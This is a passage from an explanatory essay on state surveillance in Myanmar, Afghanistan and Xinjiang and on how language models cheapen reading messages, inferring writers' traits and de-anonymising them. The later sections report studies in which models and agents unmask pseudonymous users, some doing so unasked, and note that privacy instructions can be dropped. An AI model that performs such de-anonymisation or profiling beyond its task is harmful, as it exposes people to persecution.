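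Myanmar's army was better placed because it already controlled much of the state and could buy surveillance equipment from abroad. Human Rights Myanmar says that Huawei, Dahua and Hikvision supplied cameras and facial recognition, and that another Chinese firm, Geedge Networks, supplied equipment that monitors internet traffic. Mobile operators installed Geedge's equipment in their data centres and must hand over users' data on demand. Human Rights Myanmar fears that the army will eventually use AI to give people risk scores, much as police platforms in Xinjiang flag people for investigation.

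The staff who run such a system can also sell access to it. A striking teacher in Yangon paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about US$16, to find out whether the database listed him as a striker. It did not, and he began travelling without fear. Another man's application for a new identity card failed because the database had no number for his grandfather, who died in 1956. He told Frontier Myanmar that he had solved the problem with a bribe of 250,000 kyat. Central records had replaced some intermediaries but created others, who were loyal to neither the army nor its opponents.

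### Where the army cannot send police

In Myanmar's October 2024 census, officials counted just over 32 million people and missed about 20 million. The army had lost a lot of territory the previous year, and the areas it does not hold are the closest modern equivalent of Scott's illegible periphery.

ACLED's data for 2026 show that targeted arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, are most common in the urban centres of Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay regions, which the army controls tightly. In the main conflict zones, which include Chin, Kayin and Rakhine states and parts of the central plains, the army relies more on airstrikes, drones and artillery. ACLED recorded more than a dozen mass killings by the army in the first half of the year, which killed over 450 civilians. Another group, Data for Myanmar, counts more than 125,000 homes burned since the coup.

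Living beyond the army's reach therefore gives people some protection from arrest and conscription, but not from attack. Scott lists air power among the technologies that ended the old refuges. The army can use it to kill people it cannot count, but not to tax or draft them.

This pattern has more to do with the army's lack of police who can go to people's homes in resistance areas than with missing records. The army's database includes old paper files from almost the whole country, so it has at least a poor record of many people in those areas. The large gap in the census is probably more a result of lost control than a cause of it.

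The records endanger people again when they leave the periphery. Unlawful Conscription Watch documented the conscription of 3,993 people from Rakhine, many of whom were seized at checkpoints while trying to escape the fighting. In Shan State, police arrested a university student because the database listed her as having financed terrorism three years earlier. She had not known about the listing. The periphery protects people much less if they depend on the cities for work, study or medicine than if they can stay at home.

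The army has also drawn soldiers from the areas it controls to fight in the rest of the country. The defectors' institute says conscription made possible the army's counter-offensives in northern Shan, Chin and Kayin states, among other places. Precolonial kings likewise drew soldiers from the rice plains, where they could find people. If the army recovers more territory, its officials will be able to use the database on more of the people listed in it.

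### Deleting data in an emergency

Emergency deletion means erasing records, or cutting off access to them, before a hostile ruler can use them. The resistance fighters who attacked Amsterdam's registry had to break in and burn the cards, but the owner of a modern database can in principle shut it down from abroad. Emergency deletion still requires enough warning, a list of every copy and someone with the authority to carry it out.

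Afghans and Americans seem to have tried parts of this in August 2021. Afghan military units burned documents and destroyed computers, according to Rimmer, but the main payroll and service records were in the ministries. If the adviser's account is right, the US government withdrew the payroll servers with a week to spare. That would have been a success, although the bank and hospitals kept their own records of the same soldiers.

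The military handled some of its scanners much less carefully. Researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, found used biometric devices for sale online that still contained sensitive data. They alerted the US Defense Department, which referred them to the manufacturer. Two and a half months later, they could still order another device. If the military did not wipe these devices before disposing of them, it is unlikely to have wiped others during an evacuation.

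Most later proposals concern what should happen before a crisis. Human Rights Watch called on donors to publish what data the Taliban might have seized, what risks they had assessed beforehand and how they had informed the people affected. The US government, the European Union and the World Bank had not given it a substantive answer by the time it published its findings. In July 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee called for minimum safeguards for datasets whose exposure could cost lives, according to MLex's *UK defense ministry's Afghan data breach a systemic failure, lawmakers say* (2026).

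Officials are likely to delay deleting records because of the harm it would do. Erasing a payroll stops soldiers' wages when the government most needs them to fight, and anyone who heard of the order would conclude that the government expects to fall. Keeping a copy abroad would allow payments to resume, but whoever holds the copy could use it.

Some Afghans had tried to protect themselves years earlier by hiding their occupations. A former deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer because he expected the Taliban to get the records one day. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had left out their profession. But the Supreme Court's payroll also held the judges' fingerprints, so anyone who could search both systems could still identify them as judges.

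## Xinjiang: joining many data sources to watch a whole region

In Xinjiang, a region in the far northwest that it has ruled since 1949, the Chinese Communist Party had money, engineers, firm control of the territory and an identity number for every citizen. The Taliban, by contrast, could only partly use the databases they captured, and Myanmar's generals had to build theirs while fighting a war. From 2016 the Party used all its advantages against some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and by credible estimates it held up to a million of them in "political education" camps. Xinjiang is therefore a place where central records should have been able to replace local intermediaries, if they can do so anywhere.

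Police ran much of this campaign through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combined data about residents and flagged people for officials to investigate. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks and dates from 2016 to 2019. The fullest account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that connected officials to the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers could not see the central database without a password, but the app's forms and source code showed what information officials had to collect and what kinds of behaviour triggered an investigation.

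### What the platform joined

Machines collected much of the data. Cameras, some with facial recognition, supplied images, and "wifi sniffers" picked up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. People at checkpoints knew a machine was reading their face or identity card, but some gates also collected identifiers from their phones without their knowledge. The platform also drew on data from electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where from July 2016 drivers had to swipe an identity card before filling up.

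Police also copied the contents of phones. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) describes a leaked database from Urumqi, the regional capital, which police maintained using software from the company Landasoft. At checkpoints, officers plugged people's phones into a device called the "anti-terrorism sword", which searched them for banned files and passed the data to the platform. In just under two years, police collected nearly 11 million text messages in and around the city, which has 3.5 million people.

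Officials typed in the rest during home visits, on the street and inside the camps. The app prompted them for a person's height, blood type, car colour, political affiliation, religious status and bank account number. It also listed 36 types of people for special attention.

Petrol stations, phone companies and police all recorded people's national identity numbers. These numbers were the common identifier for record linkage, the joining of entries about the same person from separate databases.

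The links between data sources still had gaps. When an identity card dropped out of the data, the platform sent an official to find out why, and the reasons he could choose from included criminal detention and political education. Evidently the system did not reliably record when the state itself had detained someone.

### From a flag to a house visit

The platform checked, for example, whether people were driving cars registered to someone else. A petrol station recorded the number plate and the driver's identity card. If the driver was not the registered owner, the platform sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official questioned the people involved and chose an explanation from a menu, such as that the driver had borrowed the car or that the owner had sold it without transferring the registration. He then recorded whether the matter looked suspicious enough for the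 police to take further.

Human Rights Watch found that many of the platform's rules were simple if-then rules. They covered people who used more electricity than normal, stayed abroad too long, left their registered district or used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. A relative's new phone number was also enough to prompt an investigation. These rules were far less sophisticated than AI that reads free text. The researchers could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods, though the Urumqi files show police relying increasingly on facial recognition.

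The app could instruct officers at checkpoints to collect information from a person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. A man named Alim, whom police had released from detention without charge, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. The police advised him to stay at home.

According to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's confidential *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), in one week of June 2017 the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 people flagged as suspicious in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", and arrested another 706 as criminal suspects. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. A further 5,508 were "temporarily unable to be detained".

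That last group was more than a fifth of the total. The bulletin's explanations describe problems that any tax office with an old register would have. Some people had moved away or were using phones registered to someone else, and others had died but their documents were still being used by other people. The Party responded by sending police, village organisations, visiting work teams and groups of ten households door to door.

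The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that between July 2016 and June 2017 the authorities flagged 1,869,310 people for using Zapya, a file-sharing app. That is well above most estimates of how many people the camps held, so being flagged did not automatically mean being detained. Grose writes in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation* that neighbourhood and village committees decided who went to the camps.

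The flags the authorities worked from were poor evidence of danger. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which gave the reason for each detention. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism in about a tenth of cases, and did not accuse even those people of committing or plotting violence. The platform had logged, to the second, four calls that one woman, "Ms. T", received from a foreign number in March 2017. Researchers rang the number and reached her sister.

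### The people behind the system

All this checking took many people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and watch families, or one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. A later campaign required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project, police and their helpers in Urumqi filed more than 400,000 internal reports between April 2017 and April 2019, or about 550 a day.

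The Intercept's documents give figures for one neighbourhood, Qidaowan, which had about 30,000 residents and 40 street-corner police stations. In one week in April 2018, officers there searched 2,057 phones, scanned 935 faces and sent in 237 intelligence reports, but found no suspects. In other parts of the city, police noted complaints of three or more phone checks in a night.

Such figures suggest that the state still needed intermediaries despite its records. The platform could supply a name, an address and a reason for suspicion, but someone had to go to the house and report back. The state had changed who did this work, and it was removing many of the people through whom an outsider might once have had to deal with Uyghur society. One Urumqi police station listed 60 people involved in unauthorised preaching, 50 of whom were in custody. Grose cites a report from Qizilsu prefecture that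 the authorities had detained, imprisoned or re-educated more than 600 farmers and herders who were Party members. The visiting officials who took over the work drew state salaries and had no local following to protect.

The officials who carried out the platform's missions could still deceive their superiors. One told Human Rights Watch that at first the police took away anyone he and his colleagues marked as suspicious. When quotas for arrests came in, they picked up drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy. Later, tired and perhaps ashamed, the officials rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in the fields for the past few days. If he said yes, they entered that and left.

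The app was partly a defence against such conduct. It scored officials on their tasks and logged their location when they submitted information. A supervisor could check that an official had gone to the right house, but not whether he had asked an honest question. Scott's detective had the same difficulty with his local tracker. In *The Karakax List*, Adrian Zenz, a researcher who has published many of the leaked documents, calls Xinjiang's system of government labour-intensive. He thinks its greatest long-term liability is that it has completely replaced trust with control.

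### Xinjiang in 2025 and 2026

Much less is known about the platform today. Kondi (2026), in *Hardwired Repression*, still describes it in the present tense as one of the systems that process surveillance data in the region, but the study's new evidence concerns the buildings and computers that such systems need. Kondi searched about 420,000 projects approved by authorities in Xinjiang for references to data centres, and found that one state-owned telephone company ran at least four data centres there. In October 2024, a vocational school in Yanqi county ordered a surveillance system for about US$113,000. Its 15 facial recognition devices control entry to the canteen and other buildings, and send staff an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew.

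In August 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that mass surveillance was continuing, that some camps appeared to have closed and that hundreds of thousands of people were still in prison. Its statement did not mention the platform. Courts had taken over much of the camps' role. Grose notes that prosecutors in Xinjiang charged 540,826 people between 2017 and early 2022, and Chinese courts convict almost everyone they try.

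The best recent account of local policing comes from Zhang Yabo, who was a village policeman in Hotan until he resigned and fled China in late 2023. He told Zenz, who reports their conversations in *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, that early that year officials received quotas for detentions of up to 15 days. To fill them, they searched the previous ten years of residents' lives for offences such as missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumb-bells. Old records were useful because almost everyone had done something that could serve as a pretext.

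The system may also have spread beyond Xinjiang. In January 2020 the company that built it had a contract worth nearly US$43 million for a similar platform in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim population. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the authorities there were using it.

### Surveillance and unrest in the rest of China

Cameras, camps and checkpoints arrived in Xinjiang together, so we cannot tell from that case how much the technology itself contributed. Two studies of China as a whole come closer to isolating its effect.

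*AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchasing contracts. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the study used the weather, which affects how common protests are and is outside officials' control. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest, although places that bought more cameras may also have hired more police or trained them better. The study also counts only unrest reported in the news, so it would miss protests that officials hid.

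Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) studies how a government's other policies change once it can watch people better. A ruler who cannot tell his opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population content by spending on things like schools and clinics. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this on Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, comparing changes in counties that had just adopted one with changes over the same period in counties that had not. After adoption, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

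This would help a captor considerably, because he could rule without first buying the support of people who did not want him. But the precise targeting in Xu's theory is hard to find in Xinjiang. Officials there had more data than those in any ordinary county, and they used it to detain hundreds of thousands of people for praying, travelling or telephoning relatives. Better information lets a government narrow its repression, but it may not want to if it suspects a whole people.

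### Evasive data

Xu assumes that rulers can learn what people really think through surveillance. Many political scientists doubt this. People who fear a ruler hide their opinions from him, and officials who fear him hide bad news, so the harsher he is, the less he can believe what he hears. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI does not remove the problem. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people, particularly because real opponents are rare, and this creates new grievances. If it is high, they miss some opponents. Better software can improve this trade-off but not eliminate it, because people change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for. Officials also adjust the figures to please their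 superiors, and a computer can make bad figures look authoritative.

Their main example is the health code that China used during the Covid-19 pandemic, a green, yellow or red status on each person's phone that determined where they could go. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. This harmed the central government, because people saw that officials could use a system supposedly meant for disease control to restrict movement for other reasons. Protests against the Covid restrictions broke out in several cities that November, and Beijing lifted most of the rules within weeks.

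Much in the leaked files from Xinjiang supports the argument. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who lived in Kashgar, told The Intercept that groups of ten families had to report somebody every week and made things up when they had nothing to write. Police in one Urumqi district complained about tips that only inflated the numbers, such as reports of children urinating in a lift or of residents being cheated when buying mooncakes online.

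Officials also passed false information up the hierarchy. Zhang worked at the headquarters of Hotan County's camps in 2019 and saw county officials conceal from their superiors how many people they had interned. They had obeyed orders to detain people on a large scale, but feared punishment for running an "unstable" county. In Atush, the official Shao Xiangli had a quota of villagers to move into jobs elsewhere. In his published diary, which Grose quotes, he describes going through 454 people with the village Party secretary to decide whom they could "designate" as transferred, and finding very few.

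The usual reply is that behaviour is harder to fake than opinion. A villager can praise the Party to a visiting official without meaning it, but cannot easily make a phone record a journey it did not take. In 2017, researchers funded by a police-backed laboratory in Urumqi were working on this principle, hoping to learn how people lived from their phones and checkpoint records instead of asking them. Hiding was also difficult. Some people in Urumqi switched to old phones to avoid the searches, but the platform looked for gaps in the data as well as suspicious entries. The grounds for detention on the Aksu list include repeatedly switching off one's phone and having no fixed address. People in upland Southeast Asia could often disappear from the records by moving, but moving within Xinjiang produced a new record.

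The reply is convincing about where people are and whom they contact, which is most of what the police need for an arrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this when they say that AI identifies known suspects well. The reply is weaker about what behaviour means. Human Rights Watch (2023) examined files on about 1,400 Urumqi residents' phones that matched a police list of banned material, and found that 57 per cent of the files were apparently common Islamic religious texts. The files were on the phones, but they were not evidence of violence.

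People can also change what they do without changing their minds. Police recorded 80,000 fewer visits to one Urumqi mosque over four months than a year earlier, a drop of more than 96 per cent. They could not tell from this how many of the missing worshippers had stopped believing. That would hardly matter to a ruler who wanted only empty mosques, but it would matter a great deal to one who needed to know whether people would fight for him in a crisis, or rise against him when the police were busy elsewhere.

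The argument about thresholds also depends on errors harming the ruler. They harmed the ruler in 2022, when Covid controls angered people across China at once. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained huge numbers of harmless people for three years without losing control of the region. The people they wronged belonged to minorities without allies in the government, and the police outmatched them everywhere. Arbitrary arrests may even have helped the authorities keep control, since people who could not tell what was forbidden avoided anything that might be.

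### Holding power and taking it

The Party already controlled Xinjiang when it built the platform. Its police, courts, village committees and state companies were in place, and it could order 200,000 people to leave their offices and visit farmers. The platform helped it keep and deepen that control, above all by making it hard for opponents to meet, travel or communicate unnoticed. Anyone trying to take power would face the same obstacles. A population watched this closely can hardly organise a rebellion, and plotting would be risky for officials too, because the app records their movements and performance.

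A faction that succeeded anyway, or that took over from the top, would inherit a powerful tool. Xinjiang is partial evidence of how easily such a tool changes hands. In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor announced that it had won a contract to gather data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag anything unusual. Chen Quanguo became the region's Party secretary only that August, and within a year he was using the resulting platform to fill camps. Ma Xingrui replaced him in December 2021, removed the most visible police measures and continued the coercion in less visible ways. Chen Xiaojiang took over in July 2025.

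But Beijing appointed all three men, and their subordinates had no reason to question their authority. A usurper would need the same police, programmers and visiting officials to accept his orders while many of them might be waiting to see who won. The files would help him find those who refused, but he would still need enough others willing to arrest them. Some of the files might also be missing. In early 2020, with the camps under international scrutiny, the authorities ordered local security forces to destroy every document about them, according to Zhang.

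## Language models that read messages, records and posts

The surveillance platform in Xinjiang worked mostly with facts that officials or machines had already recorded as separate entries, such as a number plate or an electricity reading. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. It can take ordinary writing, such as a letter, a court file or ten years of forum posts, and turn the facts in it into separate entries itself.

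### From a message to a record

Take an invented message to a friend:

> Can't do Thursday, I'm on nights at the hospital till the rota changes, and my sister's lot are over from Cork for the christening. Tell Marek he'll get his ladder back when the van's fixed. His speech about the water charges was spot on, by the way.

A language model could turn it into something like this within seconds.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
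|---|---|---|
| Work | Hospital, night shifts | Stated |
| Family | Sister, probably living in or near Cork | Implied |
| Religion | Christian family, perhaps not practising | Inferred from the christening |
| Vehicle | Van, currently off the road | Stated |
| Associate | Marek, who lends the writer tools | Implied |
| Opinion | Opposes water charges | Guessed |

The last entry may be wrong, because the message does not show which side Marek took. The message also starts a second record, which lists Marek as someone who makes speeches about water charges, even though he has written nothing.

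Unlike the Tuscans of 1427, the writer had no form to obstruct. Nor did an official have to decide in advance what to ask. Officials cannot recover people's religion from a census that left it out, but they can search the same stored messages again for every new question. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had to order people to declare their Jewish grandparents. With a country's stored correspondence and a language model, they could have started looking for clues to Jewish ancestry without announcing anything. The results would have been much less complete than the register they obtained, because few people write to their friends about their grandparents' religion.

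The same applies to sound and pictures. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI system questions about video footage in ordinary language. He has argued that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible, and that AI makes mass spying possible. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, borrows a similar distinction from the researcher Zoe Hitzig, in which surveillance tracks what people do, where they go and what they buy, while spying tries to work out their intentions from what they say, think and feel. Yank-Jacobs argues that until recently, governments and companies could collect far more information than they could interpret.

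Some of these interpretations are hard to check. Yank-Jacobs mentions studies that claim to detect illness from a person's tone of voice, and one that guessed the personalities of almost 100,000 business graduates from their photographs. An official can find out whether a nurse works nights, but he has no easy way to check whether a face belongs to a disloyal person. A ruler who trusts such guesses may fill his files with false information.

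### What models infer about a writer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how well language models read people's posts. They took 520 public profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms. They read the 5,814 comments themselves and noted, where they could, each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Then they gave the comments to nine language models.

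GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine models, agreed with the researchers on 85.5 per cent of the 1,066 facts about the writers that the researchers were fairly sure of. Agreement was highest on sex and lowest on income, at 62.5 per cent. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. In an example based on the real comments, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

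After commercial software had removed every place name, date, organisation and number it could detect, GPT-4 still identified about 55 per cent of locations correctly, down from 86 per cent.

These scores measure agreement with human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true. The researchers also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary person gives away, but better evidence that a machine can very cheaply replace a clerk who reads other people's writing.

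### Putting names to anonymous writing

De-anonymisation means working out who is behind data or writing that carries no name. It is harder than guessing someone's age or city. Before language models, computer scientists could do it with data arranged in tables. In a well-known case, two of them matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to signed reviews on another website. But such methods had little to compare in ordinary prose, and paying detectives to read everyone's writing was too expensive.

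Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models remove that obstacle. They found 987 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links from those accounts and mixed them with others to make a pool of about 89,000. For each LinkedIn profile, the system had to pick the matching account or decline to answer. When they set it cautiously enough that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. The older method, adapted from the Netflix case, found 0.1 per cent.

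In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and asked the system to match them. It matched about a third of the users at the same level of accuracy. The system did much better when people had written more. Among users who discussed films in different Reddit communities, it matched 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90 per cent of its answers correct in each case.

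The researchers also had AI agents, models that can carry out a series of steps such as web searches, try to identify 338 Hacker News users on the open internet. The agents named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but at a higher price.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix data. When given the fewest clues, their agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56 per cent for the older matching method. The agents sometimes identified people while doing other tasks, without being asked to.

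People who put a link to their LinkedIn profile on a forum are not hiding, so such experiments probably make the task look easier than it is. In the most recent one, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a model wrote 822 fictitious interviews about work, each based on a real person who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The interviews omitted names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. But when Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real, anonymised interviews published by the AI company Anthropic, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent.

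Some of that gap may be due to the small model used for the real interviews, and to the difficulty of verifying a match when nobody has the right answers. Much of it probably arises because most people have no web page about their careers. A government can compare an anonymous text with tax, school and employment files that are not on the web. The experiments therefore overstate how easily a stranger with a search engine could identify the average person, but may understate how easily a state could.

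Two of Wen and Li's five best set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ruler could use these even if foreign AI companies refused to serve him. Instructions to respect privacy cut average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews from 75 to 22 per cent, but he could leave those instructions out.

Removing names from the interviews, the usual precaution, did not help much, and at least one model still identified 85 per cent of the people in the sample. When the researchers instead replaced some true facts with plausible false ones, average accuracy fell to 34 per cent, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. People who want to stay anonymous might therefore do better to add a few false details than to leave out true ones.

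A failed search can also harm someone who had nothing to do with the text. When a model had the right name in its search results but rejected it, it usually named someone else.

Many governments have quicker ways to find out who wrote something than de-anonymising the text with a language model. In Myanmar, for example, the army can ask the phone company. De-anonymisation matters more when a company abroad refuses to help, or when the text is a leaflet, a leak to a newspaper or a complaint written years ago under an earlier government.

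### The Stasi and the price of reading

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had to use people to listen to other people. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's count of about 189,000 informants in 1989, in a country of 16 million. The Stasi also had about 91,000 full-time staff, so informants and staff together made up about one person in 57.

Even this organisation could not have read everything East Germans might write today. Suppose ten million people each produce 5,000 words a day in messages, emails and transcribed calls. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 20 minutes to read each person's daily output, without taking notes. Reading everyone's would take 3.3 million hours, which is a day's full-time work for about 417,000 readers, or one reader for every 24 people.

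AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 5,000 words are roughly 6,700 tokens. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), puts the price of a fairly good open model at ten cents per million tokens of input. The sum is then:

10,000,000 people × 6,700 tokens = 67 billion tokens a day

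67,000 million tokens × $0.10 = $6,700 a day

That is about $2.4 million a year, or 24 cents for each person. The model's answers cost extra, and a more capable model would cost more. But even at a hundred times the price, the bill would be about $245 million a year, which most governments could afford.

Video is far more expensive to analyse than text. Patel estimates that having a model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 per camera. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives a figure of the same order, about ten cents per hour of video. He also cites a programmer who calculated that a model could examine the programmer's library of 68,000 photos for $1.68. Patel expects the cost of a given level of ability to keep falling tenfold each year. If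 he is right, analysing the camera footage would cost about $300 million a year by 2028.

Governments also hold much text that nobody has had time to read. Patrick McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that the US Treasury's financial crimes office receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. If each report were 5,000 tokens long, a model could read a year's worth for $2,000 at Patel's price. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance, though it does not create authoritarian practices.

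The $6,700 covers only the reading. Someone still has to intercept or seize the messages, and end-to-end encryption can make that difficult without access to the phones. A model also reads only what people write down or say near a microphone. A Stasi informant, by contrast, could join a church discussion group, steer it towards a quarrel and report what people said in the garden afterwards. A model also doesn't make arrests or visit homes, which took large numbers of officials even in Xinjiang. The saving is therefore much greater for clerical work than for work that has to be done in person.

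Language models may help a new ruler most by reducing his need for informants, who take years to recruit and may stop reporting when the government changes. Someone who took over a country's stored messages could start using a model to read them on the first day, if he had the computers and a few engineers to run them.

### A million false alarms

Cheap reading makes it tempting to search everyone, and searching everyone for something rare produces mostly mistakes. Suppose a ruler wants to find active plotters, who make up one person in 10,000, and has a test that is 99 per cent accurate. It flags 99 per cent of plotters and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. In a country of 100 million people, the results would be:

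| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 98,990,100 | 99,990,000 |
| Total | 1,009,800 | 98,990,200 | 100,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people on the list are plotters. In general, if p is the share of targets in the population, s the share of targets that the test flags and f the share of other people it flags by mistake, then

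share of the list who are targets = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

For half the list to be genuine, f would have to fall to about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than in the example. A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running such a test, also 99 per cent accurate, on the list would leave 9,801 plotters and about 10,000 others. But if the first model mistook a sarcastic joke for a threat, a second may well make the same mistake.

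Lermen and colleagues report a result that seems to avoid this problem. They calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9 per cent of the matches, with 90 per cent of its answers correct. To do so, it would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The experiment included 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low a rate, so the claim may be true but is closer to a projection than a finding.

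A court could not convict people from a list that is 99 per cent wrong, but a ruler who does not care about injustice may still find it useful. It narrows 100 million suspects to one million, and a person on it is about a hundred times more likely to be a plotter than someone picked at random. If questioning each person took an officer one day, about 4,000 officers could question everyone on the list in a year. The ruler could also detain them all, since the Chinese authorities kept control of Xinjiang while detaining people on that scale.

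People can still have a reason to obey under such a policy. In the example, a loyal subject has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on the list and a plotter 99 per cent, so loyalty remains much safer. The difference shrinks if plotters learn to avoid the test. If they use private code words and the test catches only half of them, the list is almost as long as before but misses 5,000 plotters.

The errors are most dangerous to the ruler when he searches the people he depends on. A new ruler has good reason to screen the army and civil service, where a few conspirators could remove him. If 200 of two million soldiers and officials are plotting, the same test finds 198 of them and flags about 20,000 loyal colleagues. Arresting everyone flagged could leave ministries short of staff and give frightened officers a reason to join the next plot. If he investigates them one by one, the remaining plotters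 may have time to act.

A regime can fall even when it has an accurate list of its opponents. In a report of 1 June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups in East Germany and described their contacts with named Western journalists. The Berlin Wall opened five months later. By then hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom belonged to no such group, had joined demonstrations, and the country's leaders were unwilling to order troops to shoot.

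### Where the categories went

Scott's states had to simplify people to read them, but scholars disagree about whether language models must do the same. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that the models offer a way to avoid this simplification. It starts from Scott's point that large institutions need standard measures, which it calls thin descriptions. A school system can compare exam marks across a country, but the marks leave out how a pupil has grown. A thick description, a term the paper takes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, keeps the context that gives an act its meaning. For instance, a thumbs-up signals approval in some countries and is an insult in others.

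Until recently only people could write thick descriptions, so no institution could use them for millions of cases. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now do at least part of this work. They hope this will help hospitals, schools and online platforms take account of what matters to people. The secret police could use the same ability, though Kommers and colleagues are not writing about them. A model can usually tell whether the word "bomb" appears in a threat or a film review, which a rule that flags the word cannot do.

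Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, take a position between the two sides. They wrote about machine learning in general, before today's language models, and agree that a state no longer has to simplify society to make it legible. But they argue that the state still sorts people, using categories that software finds from regularities in the data and that even experts may be unable to explain. As an example of how this can mislead, they cite an Italian tool that compared people's spending with their declared income. It could catch a shopkeeper who took cash, but not a billionaire whose money was in an offshore trust.

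Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no system escapes simplification. They treat censuses, prices and language models as "coarse-grainings", summaries that make a complicated world manageable by leaving most of it out. A language model makes its summaries internally, in forms that may not correspond to any human concept. Because developers train it to do well on average, it does worse on rare cases, and there may be no sign when this happens. So it is likely to misread people whose language or way of life seldom appears in its training data. In a country with a highland minority, these may be the same people officials have always found hard to read.

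Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier write in the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* that AI tools create a "semblance of legibility" that may make sense to another machine but "not to the person who actually is in charge".

Kommers and colleagues are right about what a model can take in, but police cannot act on a hundred million subtle descriptions. They need a list of names, so the software has to turn each description into a score or a yes or no. Simplification still happens, but later than it used to. Earlier states chose their categories before collecting anything, and people could usually see what the categories were. A ruler with a language model can choose categories after people have written their messages, keep those categories secret and change them the next day. This helps someone who has just taken power, because he is no longer limited to the questions on his predecessor's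 forms.

But an official is less able to check the model's answers than a paper register. He can open the message that put someone on the list and judge it for himself, but he cannot read the messages of the 99 million people the model did not flag, so he will seldom learn whom it missed. With a paper register, he could visit a street and compare the houses with the cards.

Farrell and Shalizi expect officials in China, who already distort statistics, to adapt if their leaders turn to reports written by a language model. The officials could order their staff to produce documents that make the model's report flattering. Farrell and Shalizi think nobody can yet say whether the leaders or the officials would gain. Raghavan and Schneier describe similar behaviour outside government. For example, a New York restaurant named itself Thai Food Near Me so that search engines would find it.

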